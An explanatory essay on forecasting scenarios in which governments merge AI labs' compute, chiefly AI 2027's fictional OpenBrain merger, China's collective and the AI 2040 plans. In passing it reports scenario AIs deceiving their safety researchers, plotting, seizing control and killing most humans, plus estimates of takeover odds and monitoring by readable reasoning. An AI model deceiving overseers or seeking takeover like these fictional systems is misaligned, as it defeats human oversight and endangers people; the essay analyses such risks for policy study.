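# Scenarios in which governments force AI labs to merge their compute

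## AI scenarios, computing power and takeoff speed

In a forced merger of AI developers, a state closes or takes over rival AI projects and puts their computing power under one developer. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known example. In its scenario, a US president closes the projects of five trailing companies using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets presidents direct parts of private industry for national defense. Most of their chips go to the leader, a fictional firm named OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

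Forecasters care about a forced merger of compute mainly because it could speed up AI progress. A company that suddenly has two and a half times as much computing power can test more ideas and run more AI systems, so it might reach far more capable AI sooner. How much sooner depends on how AI research works, and forecasters disagree about that.

### Scenarios and other ways of looking ahead

A forecasting scenario tells one story about the future step by step, with dates, actors and numbers, while a probability forecast spreads belief over many possible outcomes without describing how any of them would unfold. *AI 2027* is a scenario. Its companion paper, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), gives probabilities for when superhuman coders will arrive, meaning AI systems that outdo the best human programmers at an AI company. The forecast assumes no large catastrophe and no slowdown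 by governments or the companies themselves. The probabilities therefore apply to a world without the kind of political intervention that leads to the merger in *AI 2027*.

Every added detail makes a story less likely to come true as told. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed this problem in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. The team wanted the story to be as plausible as possible at its level of detail, which differs from choosing the most likely event at each step. Lifland gave the example of a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome would never include it, yet the chance of it happening at least once in two years is about 52%. On large matters, including government involvement, the team tried to show what it thought most likely. It then added details it knew were improbable, such as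 a merger of exactly six companies in November 2027.

Some institutions write sets of scenarios to map a range of futures. The think tank CFG began its set with 25 parameters that could shape the course of AI, a method with precedents in Shell's energy scenarios and the socio-economic pathways of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. AI 2027 came from repeatedly asking what would happen next. Readers therefore learn less from it about the range of futures and more about how one event leads to another, including what would make a president want a merger and what the merged company would do afterwards.

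Some of those links came from tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies and decide their moves as a crisis develops. The authors drew on about 25 of these exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. Exercises can show which choices tempt people in a given position, but a few dozen are far too few to give reliable odds.

A recommendation, by contrast, describes something its author wants to happen. The same group published one, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to control the pace of AI development. Both documents have a year in the title and a story inside, so readers can easily mistake AI 2027 for a plan.

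### The status of AI 2027 and its authors' timelines

Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published AI 2027 on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which held up well enough that OpenAI hired him a year later. After breaking with OpenAI in mid-2024, he founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* recounts. Alexander, a blogger, rewrote the team's drafts to make them more readable.

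The story has two endings. In the "race" ending, which the authors wrote first, OpenBrain keeps going despite signs that its AI has goals of its own, and by 2030 AI systems control nearly everything and kill almost all humans. In the "slowdown" ending, OpenBrain gives up a few months of its lead to rebuild its AI in a form that people can monitor, and things turn out well. The merger happens in this ending. Lifland told AXRP that the team wanted to work out what success would look like, and that it tried for a while to write a version that did not depend on solving the safety problem within two or three months but came up with nothing that seemed realistic.

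*AI 2027* states in its foreword that the scenario is "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its goal is predictive accuracy. A footnote expresses the hope that the events depicted, in both endings, never happen. *AI 2027* thus presents the merger as a plausible step from a bad starting position to a good outcome, not as advice to presidents.

When AI 2027 came out, its authors considered 2027 roughly the single most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), loosely AI that can do almost any intellectual work a human can. Their medians, the dates by which each author gave even odds of AGI, were later. Kokotajlo and Lifland put the range of those medians at 2028 to 2035. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced its forecasting model. The new one, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), predicted full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one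 had, largely because the authors now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

The shift reversed in 2026. Kokotajlo's median forecast for an Automated Coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026). By August, his median was November 2027 and Lifland's was January 2030, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

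The latest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), came out on November 10, 2026, after METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland and his colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model forecast had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that makes human researchers obsolete, in 2027. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually every task will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. This was a large change for Lifland,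 who had previously expected the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, around 2030.

Whether the world is ahead of the AI 2027 scenario or behind it depends on the measure. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on the scenario's quantitative predictions was about 65% as fast as depicted, and by August the estimate was 70–90%. On AI's contribution to the speed of research, the November update puts reality five months ahead. The second measure is more relevant to a merger, because in the scenario AI systems are doing all of the AI research by the time OpenBrain puts its new chips to use.

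Some readers of the same evidence do not fully accept the new dates. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR measured the automation of AI research, whereas people with long timelines mostly doubt that an AI that excels at AI research will soon excel at everything, because training data in other fields can be hard to collect. This seems right about the evidence, but it has little bearing on the nearer forecast about AI research.

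### What developers use compute for

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems and to test research ideas. Developers measure it in floating point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications of numbers. AI 2027 estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Stocks of chips are commonly measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip, about 10¹⁵ operations per second. At 40% utilization, a rate AI 2027 uses elsewhere, one H100 would need roughly 1,600 years to train GPT-4. OpenBrain's datacenter network in late 2025, with 2.5 million H100-equivalents, would need under six hours.

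A developer divides its compute among several jobs:

- **Training.** Long runs on huge numbers of chips produce the next model.
- **Experiments.** Researchers try out ideas in smaller runs to see which ones deserve a place in the next big one. The share of compute that goes to this is experiment compute.
- **Running AI researchers.** An AI that writes code or designs experiments occupies chips while it works. In AI 2027 OpenBrain spends 6% of its compute on 200,000 copies of one model, each thinking at 30 times human speed.
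- **Serving customers.** Every answer to a paying user takes chips as well.

AI developers publish little about how they divide their compute among different uses. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies disclose this under audit. It gives an illustrative example in which research and development on new capabilities takes 64% of a company's compute and serving customers takes 19%, while the rest goes to safeguards and other research or sits idle. The numbers are invented, but they show why a merger might have a larger effect than the share of compute it combines would suggest. The new owner can also change how the chips are used, for instance by running experiments on chips that had served the customers of a rival that was shut down.

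### Takeoff and the software feedback loop

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. In AI 2027 it takes about a year, while other forecasters have argued that it would take decades.

AI improves when developers use more compute or find better algorithms, which get more capability out of the same compute. AI 2027 attributes about half of recent progress to each. Manufacturing chips and building datacenters takes time, but algorithms are software, which AI can help write. Better AI speeds up research, which produces better AI, and this loop can continue without new chips. AI 2027 expresses the effect as a progress multiplier, the number of times faster a project improves its software with AI help than without it.

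In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander argues that if compute stays constant while algorithms improve ten times as fast, AI as a whole will improve about five times as fast, because algorithms account for half of the usual progress. Skeptics answer that finding better algorithms also takes compute, since researchers must run experiments to test their ideas, so a lack of chips would slow even a brilliant AI. Alexander grants that the objection is partly right but thinks many small gains remain, such as researchers who think faster, and that they compound. Part of the support is a survey in which the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and no additional compute. Most said they would work somewhat faster. This is thin evidence for a one-year takeoff, since the researchers were guessing about helpers they had never had.

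The group's later model defines the condition for a fast takeoff more exactly. It simulates a project that automates coding and then research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments and learning from them. A fast takeoff usually requires each doubling of AI capabilities to take less time than the last. If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before it, ten doublings take about 27 months. If each later doubling instead takes 25% longer than the one before it, ten doublings take more than 16 years.

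Which case holds depends on two forces. Doublings take longer as researchers use up the easy ideas, but less time as AI's research taste improves and each experiment yields more insight. Faster coding helps less and less as the project runs short of compute for experiments. In some of AI Futures Project's simulations, the loop fizzles out, and superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) arrives only once more chips are available. A merger at that stage would supply many chips at once.

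In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that getting from the Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 60% chance that it would take less than three years, so the takeoff in AI 2027 was faster than his median. An August 2026 update to the takeoff model lowered the chance of very fast takeoffs by accounting for the need to train a new system before a developer benefits from a software improvement.

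### One developer or several

Many takeoff models, including the AI Futures Model, follow a single project with a single stock of compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) also models a single project, to study how to fund safety work. In its model, one lab divides a growing stock of compute among capability research, safety research and customers. This simplification keeps the mathematics manageable, and modeling only the leading company may be enough to forecast when somebody first reaches a milestone.

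In reality, AI compute is spread across several companies. In AI 2027, four fifths of the world's AI compute lies outside OpenBrain before the merger, and a model of OpenBrain alone leaves that share out. A forced merger would make the assumption of a single project accurate, at least within one country. The obvious way to model the merger is to raise the project's compute and keep everything else the same. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) explains that more compute allows more AI researchers and more experiments to run in parallel. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the US could not, which would shrink the American advantage in practice even if the total number of chips stayed the same.

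A model can represent a merger of six companies by raising one number, the amount of compute a project has, but a real merger would be much harder. This simplification assumes that the president has the legal power to order the merger, that chips from different owners can work on the same research, and that ending competition between the companies has no downside. The result also depends on how much additional chips speed up research, not only on how many chips the project has.

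## How the US government merges the labs in AI 2027

The American merger in AI 2027 happens in November 2027, nine months after White House officials first discuss nationalizing OpenBrain. For most of that time the president prefers smaller steps, so the government gains influence over OpenBrain through contracts and security rules. It turns to the other companies' chips only when the American lead over China is in danger.

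### From a memo to a contingency plan

In late 2026 the Department of Defense starts hiring OpenBrain for cyber work, data analysis and research. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials Agent-2, a model that triples the pace of the company's algorithmic progress and hacks almost as well as the best humans. Someone in the administration mentions nationalizing the company, but other cabinet officials think it is too early. A staffer then writes the president a memo with options ranging from business as usual to full nationalization. His advisers, leaders of the tech industry, argue that nationalization would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs." He adds some security requirements to the defense contract and puts off any larger action.

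Chinese spies steal Agent-2 soon afterwards. The White House responds by placing military and intelligence staff on OpenBrain's security team, and by May everyone who works on the company's models needs a security clearance. Officials impose some of the same measures on the trailing companies.

OpenBrain has reasons to put up with this. AI 2027 explains in its footnotes that only the executive branch can stop the company, because Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the president. The White House can also do OpenBrain favors, perhaps including steps to slow its competitors. In July, those competitors' newest AIs are approaching the level that OpenBrain's automated coder reached in January. That six-month gap is very large, because OpenBrain is by then making about a year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress every month. The competitors ask for immediate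 regulations to hold OpenBrain back, but the president has already taken its side.

The merger first appears in August, as one of the government's contingency plans. Officials can now see that AI systems are doing most of the AI research, and they prepare in case China catches up. Under the merger plan, the government would use the Defense Production Act (DPA) to take the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. Another plan, kept as a last resort, is a military attack on Chinese datacenters. DeepCent is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AIs speed up its research 10-fold, compared with 25-fold at OpenBrain.

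Kokotajlo and Lifland doubt that the August plan would work if the companies' chief executives were determined to resist it. They write that it would then be "a huge political and legal nightmare." They suggest that the government might buy off the executives by bringing them into the project, which is roughly what the president does three months later.

### The October vote

In September OpenBrain builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety researchers find signs that the model is deceiving them, and in October a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. The White House, which also worries that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, amends the defense contract to create an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government employees. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but drops the idea after employees protest. The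 committee then votes on whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4, and each of the scenario's two endings follows a different result.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the American developers never merge. Officials had drafted the August plan in case China threatened the American lead, and in this ending the lead grows. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in exchange for a pause, but the president refuses. The trailing American companies play no further part in the story. The closest thing to a merger comes in 2029, when the American and Chinese AIs jointly design a successor and both countries replace their own systems with it, though this does not put one developer in charge of the chips.

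In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. Researchers cut the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory and question isolated copies about their past work. The copies contradict one another, which gives OpenBrain enough evidence to shut the model down. Its replacement, Safer-1, still has the wrong goals, but it reasons in readable English, so researchers can spot any substantial plotting.

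AI 2027 quantifies the slowdown from this choice. Agent-4 could speed up AI research 70-fold, but Safer-1 speeds it up barely 20-fold. A year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress would therefore take about 18 days instead of 5. DeepCent has not slowed down, so it is catching up in November, and by December the two developers have AIs of similar capability.

The president combines the companies after OpenBrain has given up much of its software advantage for the sake of safety, to try to make up for the loss with hardware. The government had considered the same measure in August but did not use it while OpenBrain was ahead.

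### The bargain with the rival companies

The president begins by negotiating with the heads of the other companies, who want to keep their power and have a lower opinion of OpenBrain's safety record than OpenBrain does. They agree to support what Kokotajlo and colleagues call "a form of soft nationalization," in which the government gains control through contracts, oversight and bargaining without taking ownership. In return they receive concessions, including a place in the project.

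After that agreement, the president invokes the DPA and effectively shuts down the rivals' AGI projects. The companies receive some money for their compute, and their leaders share in running the merged project, whereas the August plan was to take their datacenters and give them away.

According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, the leaders of the other labs accept token payments, although they could have held out for astronomical ones, and they do not sue. They and much of their staff join OpenBrain. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that this cooperation makes the merger politically and legally possible.

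The merger is only partly forced. The president uses an emergency law, but the leaders of the affected companies have already agreed. They may have agreed partly under pressure, because their companies are far behind, the president has favored OpenBrain since at least July, and a lawsuit could easily outlast the race. AI 2027 does not describe the talks, so it is unclear how much the president threatens and how much he offers.

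The bargain is least convincing in how it affects people who aren't party to it. AI 2027 estimates that OpenBrain's computing hardware has a cost of ownership of $200 billion in 2026. In 2027, when all the companies have more compute, the rivals hand over one and a half times as much as OpenBrain has. Token payments would therefore cost somebody hundreds of billions of dollars, yet no investor in the story objects. Some of the chips may not belong to the companies whose leaders make the deal. OpenBrain gets its compute "in collaboration with a large cloud compute provider," and if its rivals do the same, the cloud providers would also have to agree.

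OpenBrain appears to remain a private company afterwards. In February 2028 it is worth $10 trillion, and a fraction of a percent of its shares is enough to buy the car factories it wants to convert to making robots. The government has gained a large say in how the company uses its AI, but AI 2027 never mentions the government taking shares.

### How the shares of compute change

The merger moves 30% of the world's AI compute from the trailing companies to OpenBrain. The table uses the August and November figures from Kokotajlo and colleagues. The last row is the remainder after subtracting the American and Chinese shares.

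| Holder | Share of world AI compute before the merger | Share after the merger |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBrain | 20% | 50% |
| Other US holders | 50% | 20% |
| China, mostly DeepCent | 10% | 10% |
| Rest of the world | 20% | 20% |

American companies hold 70% of the world's compute, but 20 percentage points of that stay outside the merged project. Kokotajlo and Lifland explain that some of these chips are scattered among small clusters, some run critical applications, and others would be too hard to gather or to bring up to the project's security standards. Security is a serious constraint after the theft of Agent-2 because a poorly protected datacenter would give Chinese spies another way in.

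The merger increases OpenBrain's compute from twice to five times that of DeepCent, its Chinese rival. In the story, this is enough for OpenBrain to regain a modest lead by February 2028.

The scenario's figures for China allow an estimate of the number of chips involved. In August 2027 the main Chinese site has 5 million H100-equivalents, which is 60% of the country's AI compute. China therefore has about 8 million in total, and the world has about 83 million. By this estimate, the merger increases OpenBrain's compute from roughly 17 million H100-equivalents to roughly 42 million. The starting figure fits *Compute Forecast*, a research supplement to the scenario, which projects that each of the largest two or three companies will have 15–20 million by the end of 2027. One of the scenario's footnotes instead gives OpenBrain 100 million in September, before the merger, but this is probably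 a mistake because it exceeds the estimated world total.

### The Oversight Committee after the merger

The merger also changes who controls OpenBrain's AI. The committee that voted in October had ten votes and represented one company and the government. The enlarged committee has five to ten technology executives from OpenBrain and its former competitors, and five to ten government officials, including the president.

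Its main power is over the Spec, the document that sets out the goals and rules the AIs are supposed to follow. Before the merger, the Spec vaguely implied a chain of command with the company's leaders at the top. Several people in the new leadership realize that control of this document might bring much wider power. A few executives and security staff could secretly add instructions that made the AIs loyal to them, then wait until the government and the public depended on those AIs.

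The committee adopts several rules to prevent this:

- The full committee must approve any change to the Spec.
- Orders from project leaders override those from other staff, but orders that the committee has formally approved come first.
- The AIs must not help with unapproved attempts to change the goals of future AIs.
- Every member can read the logs of all conversations with the models, as can the members' staff and AI assistants. Consumer data is exempt, but consumers do not yet have the most powerful models.

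The last rule is meant to stop members from using superintelligent advice to plot against one another. It works best if the members distrust each other, and the merger creates plenty of distrust by putting former competitors on the same committee. Safer-1's readable reasoning also helps, because it would make secret loyalties harder to hide.

Congress and the courts have no formal role on the committee, which becomes an issue in the 2028 presidential election. The committee has to decide who may use its AI for campaign advice, and it gives both major parties equal access, partly out of idealism and partly because a member might otherwise go to the press. The opposition candidate demands that Congress take control of the AI, and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow.

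In an appendix, Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this arrangement cannot last. People would eventually notice how much power the committee had and demand that it return that power to democratic institutions. The members would then have to give it up or use their AI to undermine democracy, and Kokotajlo and colleagues find both outcomes plausible. The members are more likely to give up power if the committee is split, since no faction could then turn all the AIs against Congress. Giving seats to the rival executives may therefore help protect democracy as well as win their consent to the merger, although it offers no protection if the members agree to keep power for themselves.

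### China's earlier merger

China begins merging its AI companies in mid-2026, more than a year before the United States. Export controls have left China with about 12% of the world's AI compute, and DeepCent is six months behind OpenBrain. The General Secretary decides to nationalize AI research. At first the companies only have to share ideas while they finish their existing work. By the end of the year they are sharing model weights, the files that contain a trained AI, and dividing tasks among their datacenters, so one site might train a new model while another runs experiments. Over a year, the best researchers join a collective led by DeepCent.

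The Chinese state also builds a Centralized Development Zone at the Tianwan nuclear power plant, with a giant datacenter and secure offices and housing. More than 80% of China's new AI chips go there in 2026, and nearly all do by summer 2027. The zone has 40% of the country's AI compute in February 2027 and 60% in August. A chart by Kokotajlo and colleagues shows the share reaching 70% by December.

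DeepCent's share of China's AI compute is larger than the zone's, because DeepCent also uses chips elsewhere. The collective has almost half of the country's AI compute by mid-2026. The rest is used for things like recommending posts on social networks, or is spread across many small clusters. In the main text, "almost all" of the country's compute is used by DeepCent by August 2027. A footnote gives lower figures, with 60% in the zone and another 15% that DeepCent uses elsewhere for less important work.

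Concentrating the chips makes them easier to defend. When the US president orders cyberattacks in retaliation for the theft of Agent-2, the zone has already cut its external connections, so the attacks do no serious immediate damage. But concentration does not make up for the shortage of chips. Even with China's compute, DeepCent has only half as much as OpenBrain has before the American merger, and it progresses half as fast.

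China's merger is also slower and more difficult than the American one. China's leader orders his country's companies to combine, and the story mentions no bargain with their owners, but the process still takes about a year. DeepCent has to connect chips of different types and lower average quality, which makes its training code slower and more likely to fail. It needs a month or two of work with the stolen Agent-2 to bring its datacenters close to American efficiency. In the United States, OpenBrain takes over compute from five companies in November and has its fivefold advantage by December, with no comparable trouble. That is very fast compared with China's year, even though OpenBrain has much better AI to help with the work by then and the 50% figure counts only compute that it can easily integrate.

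## Mergers and their alternatives in other scenarios

AI 2027 contains two quite different mergers. In the United States a private company takes over its rivals' chips, while in China the state orders its companies into a collective. People call both of these nationalization, and they use the same word for policies that leave every lab open. It can refer to at least four arrangements:

- **Takeover by the leading lab.** The state closes the weaker labs and passes their chips to the strongest one, which remains a company. The American merger in AI 2027 works this way.
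- **Government project.** The state gathers the labs' staff, chips and algorithms into one program under its own direction.
- **State control of separate labs.** The companies keep their chips and go on competing, but officials influence what they train or release.
- **Joint international project.** Several governments pool money and chips in a developer that they run together.

A government project and a takeover by the leading lab are both forced mergers, because each leaves one developer with most of the country's usable AI compute. Pooling chips affects the speed of research more than ownership does, and a state could change one without the other. It could buy shares in every lab and leave their chips separate, or pool the chips without buying any shares, as in AI 2027.

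### Aschenbrenner's government project

The best-known prediction of a government project comes from *Situational Awareness*, a long series of essays that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, before AI 2027. Aschenbrenner (2024) thought that perhaps a few hundred people, most of them in San Francisco and at the AI labs, understood what was coming. He expected the US government to catch up quickly and to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

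Aschenbrenner's chapter *IV. The Project* predicts that the leading labs will merge, that Congress will appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and that democracies will form a coalition. He puts "voluntarily" in quotation marks when he writes about the merger, so he presumably expects the government to pressure the companies. He suggests that defense contracts could create a joint venture between the labs, the large cloud companies and the government. His main reason is security, since he doubts that any startup could defend itself against all-out espionage.

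Aschenbrenner's project would get its compute partly by pooling existing chips and partly by buying new ones. The merger in AI 2027 can take effect within weeks because it only moves existing chips to a new owner. Trillions of dollars would eventually buy far more compute than that merger transfers, but chip factories and power plants take years to build, and the money has to come from Congress. Aschenbrenner's project could therefore end up much larger than OpenBrain but still come too late to affect a takeoff that lasts one year.

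The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) made the security case more strongly, writing that the Chinese Communist Party had almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab. If so, combining the labs before securing them would make matters worse, because a spy in one lab could then reach the work of all of them.

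A government project could develop AI more slowly than its chips allow. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that a team separate from the people managing the risks estimate the probability of catastrophe at each checkpoint in development. It also calls for detailed plans in case the model is stolen or insiders try to seize power. But a national project might lead other countries to speed up. RAND's *AI and Geopolitics* includes a scenario in which governments develop AI through programs like Apollo, and others start their own for fear of being left behind.

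As of December 2026, Aschenbrenner has been right that the government would become deeply involved in frontier AI. But the leading American labs remain separate companies that compete fiercely and raise the money for their own chips. His deadline has not passed, so it is too early to call his prediction of a merger wrong. So far, the United States has moved toward state control of separate labs.

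### State control without a merger

The American government began deciding who could use the most capable models before it had written rules for it. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* complained that the White House was guiding critical business decisions by "vibes." When Anthropic's Fable model went off the market in 2026 amid government action, even close observers could not tell why. A week later, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* listed the possible reasons as a security flaw that Amazon had supposedly found, the administration's dislike of Anthropic, or some combination.

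The government later set up a more regular procedure for reviewing frontier models. President Trump ordered officials to create a framework in June, and in August the White House agreed on a voluntary one with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026), the administration does not plan to publish the framework, so outsiders do not know which models it covers or which "trusted partners" receive early access.

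Each company keeps its compute under this arrangement. The government's power comes partly from executive discretion and partly from the companies' wish to stay on good terms with it. The effect on research speed is hard to judge, because a review before release does not stop a lab from using a model internally. Delaying a release could even free some chips for research, since the lab would not yet need them to serve the model to customers.

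State control of separate labs may also favor one of them over time. Lifland told AXRP that when labs have similar capabilities, the government's choice of a favorite could be decisive. A company whose AIs the government uses constantly, and whose chief executive has influence with the president, could probably crush its competitors. Their chips might then come up for sale without anyone invoking an emergency law.

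### A joint project by other countries

Proposals for a joint international project come mostly from people concerned for countries that have no leading AI lab. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) calls for a frontier AI partnership among "bridge powers," countries outside the rivalry between the United States and China. Its precedents are CERN, the European physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus. Governments would join by agreement, so none would need the power to close a company.

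The same document puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75%. Everyone else, including China, has the remaining quarter, so a partnership without either country would start with well under a third of what American companies hold. It would add another competitor and might help its members catch up, but it would have little effect on the leaders' speed unless fear of the newcomer made them hurry. A joint project by the United States and China would be different, and readers could easily assume that AI 2040 recommends one.

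### AI 2040 and the rejection of a merger

In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's recommended plan, the United States proposes a deal in 2029 to slow the race to superintelligence, and China accepts. Owners of large datacenters declare their chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. New training runs stop for a while, though companies can still run existing models. In 2030 research resumes, and developers must make almost all of it public. Capabilities rise until 2035, when AI matches the top human experts in every field, and then pause while researchers work on making AI trustworthy. A careful move toward superintelligence begins in 2040. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) summarizes the plan in detail.

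Plan A leaves the existing companies in place. Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling AI. They would have to use licensed datacenters that both countries can audit, and stay under a limit on capabilities that the two countries raise at the same rate. Each government regulates its own companies. Slower progress and published algorithms let others catch up, and dozens of companies in many countries reach the frontier.

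*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* rejects nationalization. It says that companies "do not get nationalized" and that the proposal spreads power instead of concentrating it in one AI, company or government. Krier, an AI policy commentator, had called the plan "de facto" nationalization and objected that it would force companies to give up their intellectual property and hand the state the tools of repression. The authors replied that the president can already take over a company with the Defense Production Act or block a model with export controls, and that transparency would at least let the public see what the government was doing. A reader answered that a president loses political capital by using those powers today and that the government might lose in court.

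The disagreement is partly about terminology. Under Plan A, the state decides what companies may train and makes them publish their methods, which is far more control than it has now. But the companies keep their owners, customers and competitors. Plan A is state control of separate labs under an international agreement, and it is close to the opposite of a merger in terms of who holds the compute.

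Spreading the chips among more companies does not settle who decides how to use them. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticizes the plan for describing in detail how governments will see all uses of compute but barely explaining how they will decide which uses to allow. This seems a serious gap, because two governments that jointly control the supply of new chips would have more power over the world's compute than OpenBrain has after its merger. *Additional research for Plan A* seems to acknowledge the weakness when it says it is "especially uncertain about" *AI 2040*'s treatment of American domestic governance.

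### The merger inside AI 2040

AI 2040 does contain a forced merger, in a plan it advises against. This is Plan B, one of several other ways it sketches for the United States to respond in 2029. As Hamamoto summarizes it, the president combines the staff, compute and algorithms of the major American labs in one project under presidential control. The United States then sabotages China's AI program and uses the time it gains for safety work. Other countries want proof that the United States is following its own rules, but it refuses to let foreign inspectors into its datacenters. Cyberattacks escalate to physical sabotage. By 2031 the president must choose between handing control to the AIs and moving toward war.

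Plan B is a government project like Aschenbrenner's, but its authors mean it as a warning. They think that, if executed well, it might buy more time than a slowdown by the leading lab alone, but they rate it "significantly worse" than Plan A. They also fear that a real government would carry out the plan's sabotage and skip its slowdown.

Lifland estimated how each plan would turn out if the United States attempted it starting in early 2029. Takeoff here means the period from the Automated Coder to AI that could take over the world. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the authors gave.

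| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China | About 2–3 years | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: slowdown through US regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: slowdown by the leading lab | About 1.1 years | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 year | 25% | 25–50% |

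Lifland is "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, and they don't isolate the effect of a merger. Takeoff lasts longer under Plan B than in a race even though one project has the compute of all the major American labs, presumably because the project uses its lead to work on safety. The odds of Plan B are also not the odds of a merger, since a president could sabotage China without combining the labs, or combine the labs for some other reason.

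The group has also indirectly assessed the merger in AI 2027, because its Plan C story ends by referring readers to AI 2027's slowdown ending, in which the merger takes place. The group calls Plan C "better than Plan D, but still a bad plan" and doubts that a few months of slowdown would be enough. The co-authors disagree widely about the danger. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI under Plan C at roughly 70%, while Ryan Greenblatt puts it at about 20%.

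### Why the recommendation differs from the forecast

AI 2027 was a forecast, so its president behaves as the authors thought a president might. AI 2040 instead assumes that the United States makes wise choices, although other countries still pursue their own interests. Lifland told AXRP that the geopolitical assumptions behind a safer ending for AI 2027 had seemed unrealistic to the team, but AI 2040 includes one of them, a president who wants a deal. The authors give Plan A low odds, which suggests that they still find this assumption hard to believe.

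The president also acts at a later stage of AI development in AI 2027 than in Plan A. In AI 2027 the merger comes when AI systems already do all of the AI research and China has nearly caught up, so the government has weeks to respond. Plan A begins about a year before the Automated Coder would arrive, when the United States and China can still count each other's chips and agree on rules.

The AI 2027 team has also changed its view of the industry. The scenario has one clear leader because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the team began writing in early 2024, and changing this later would have meant rewriting much of the story. Lifland now thinks a close race is more likely and that the team could have foreseen it, since no company had most of the compute. AI 2027 predicted a gap of three to nine months between the leading labs in 2025, but the actual gap was zero to two months. A close race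 weakens the case for the merger as AI 2027 describes it, because the president would have no obvious company to favor and executives only weeks behind the leader would have little reason to accept token payments.

Finally, the authors want to prevent the concentration of power that a merger would create. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026) that it would be "terrible for there to be a monopoly or oligopoly on AI." He had in mind a few chief executives, or one president, commanding armies of AI geniuses.

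The forecast and the recommendation both assume that the speed of AI progress "depends heavily on how much compute there is," as Kokotajlo told Rodriguez. This is why a merger might help OpenBrain, but it is a worry in Plan A, where the world has 60 billion H100-equivalents by 2034, about 700 times the total for August 2027 in AI 2027. Progress in Plan A stays slow only because the rules limit better algorithms and what companies may do with their chips. Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed, countries would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before the deal, and everything would go faster.

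The forecaster Tom Davidson has compared these idle possibilities to dry tinder. The proposed solution is to make the new chips easy to destroy. China would build its new datacenters in Canada and the United States would build its in Mongolia, where the rival's forces could reach them, so that neither country could keep the extra compute after breaking the deal. *Additional research for Plan A* also mentions a simpler variant that would limit compute itself more tightly and be easier to enforce.

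Kokotajlo's near-term advice also goes in the opposite direction from a merger. In testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026, he cited estimates that leading labs spend around half of their compute on AI research and development, and suggested cutting this to something like 10%. A cut from half to 10% would reduce a lab's research compute by four fifths.

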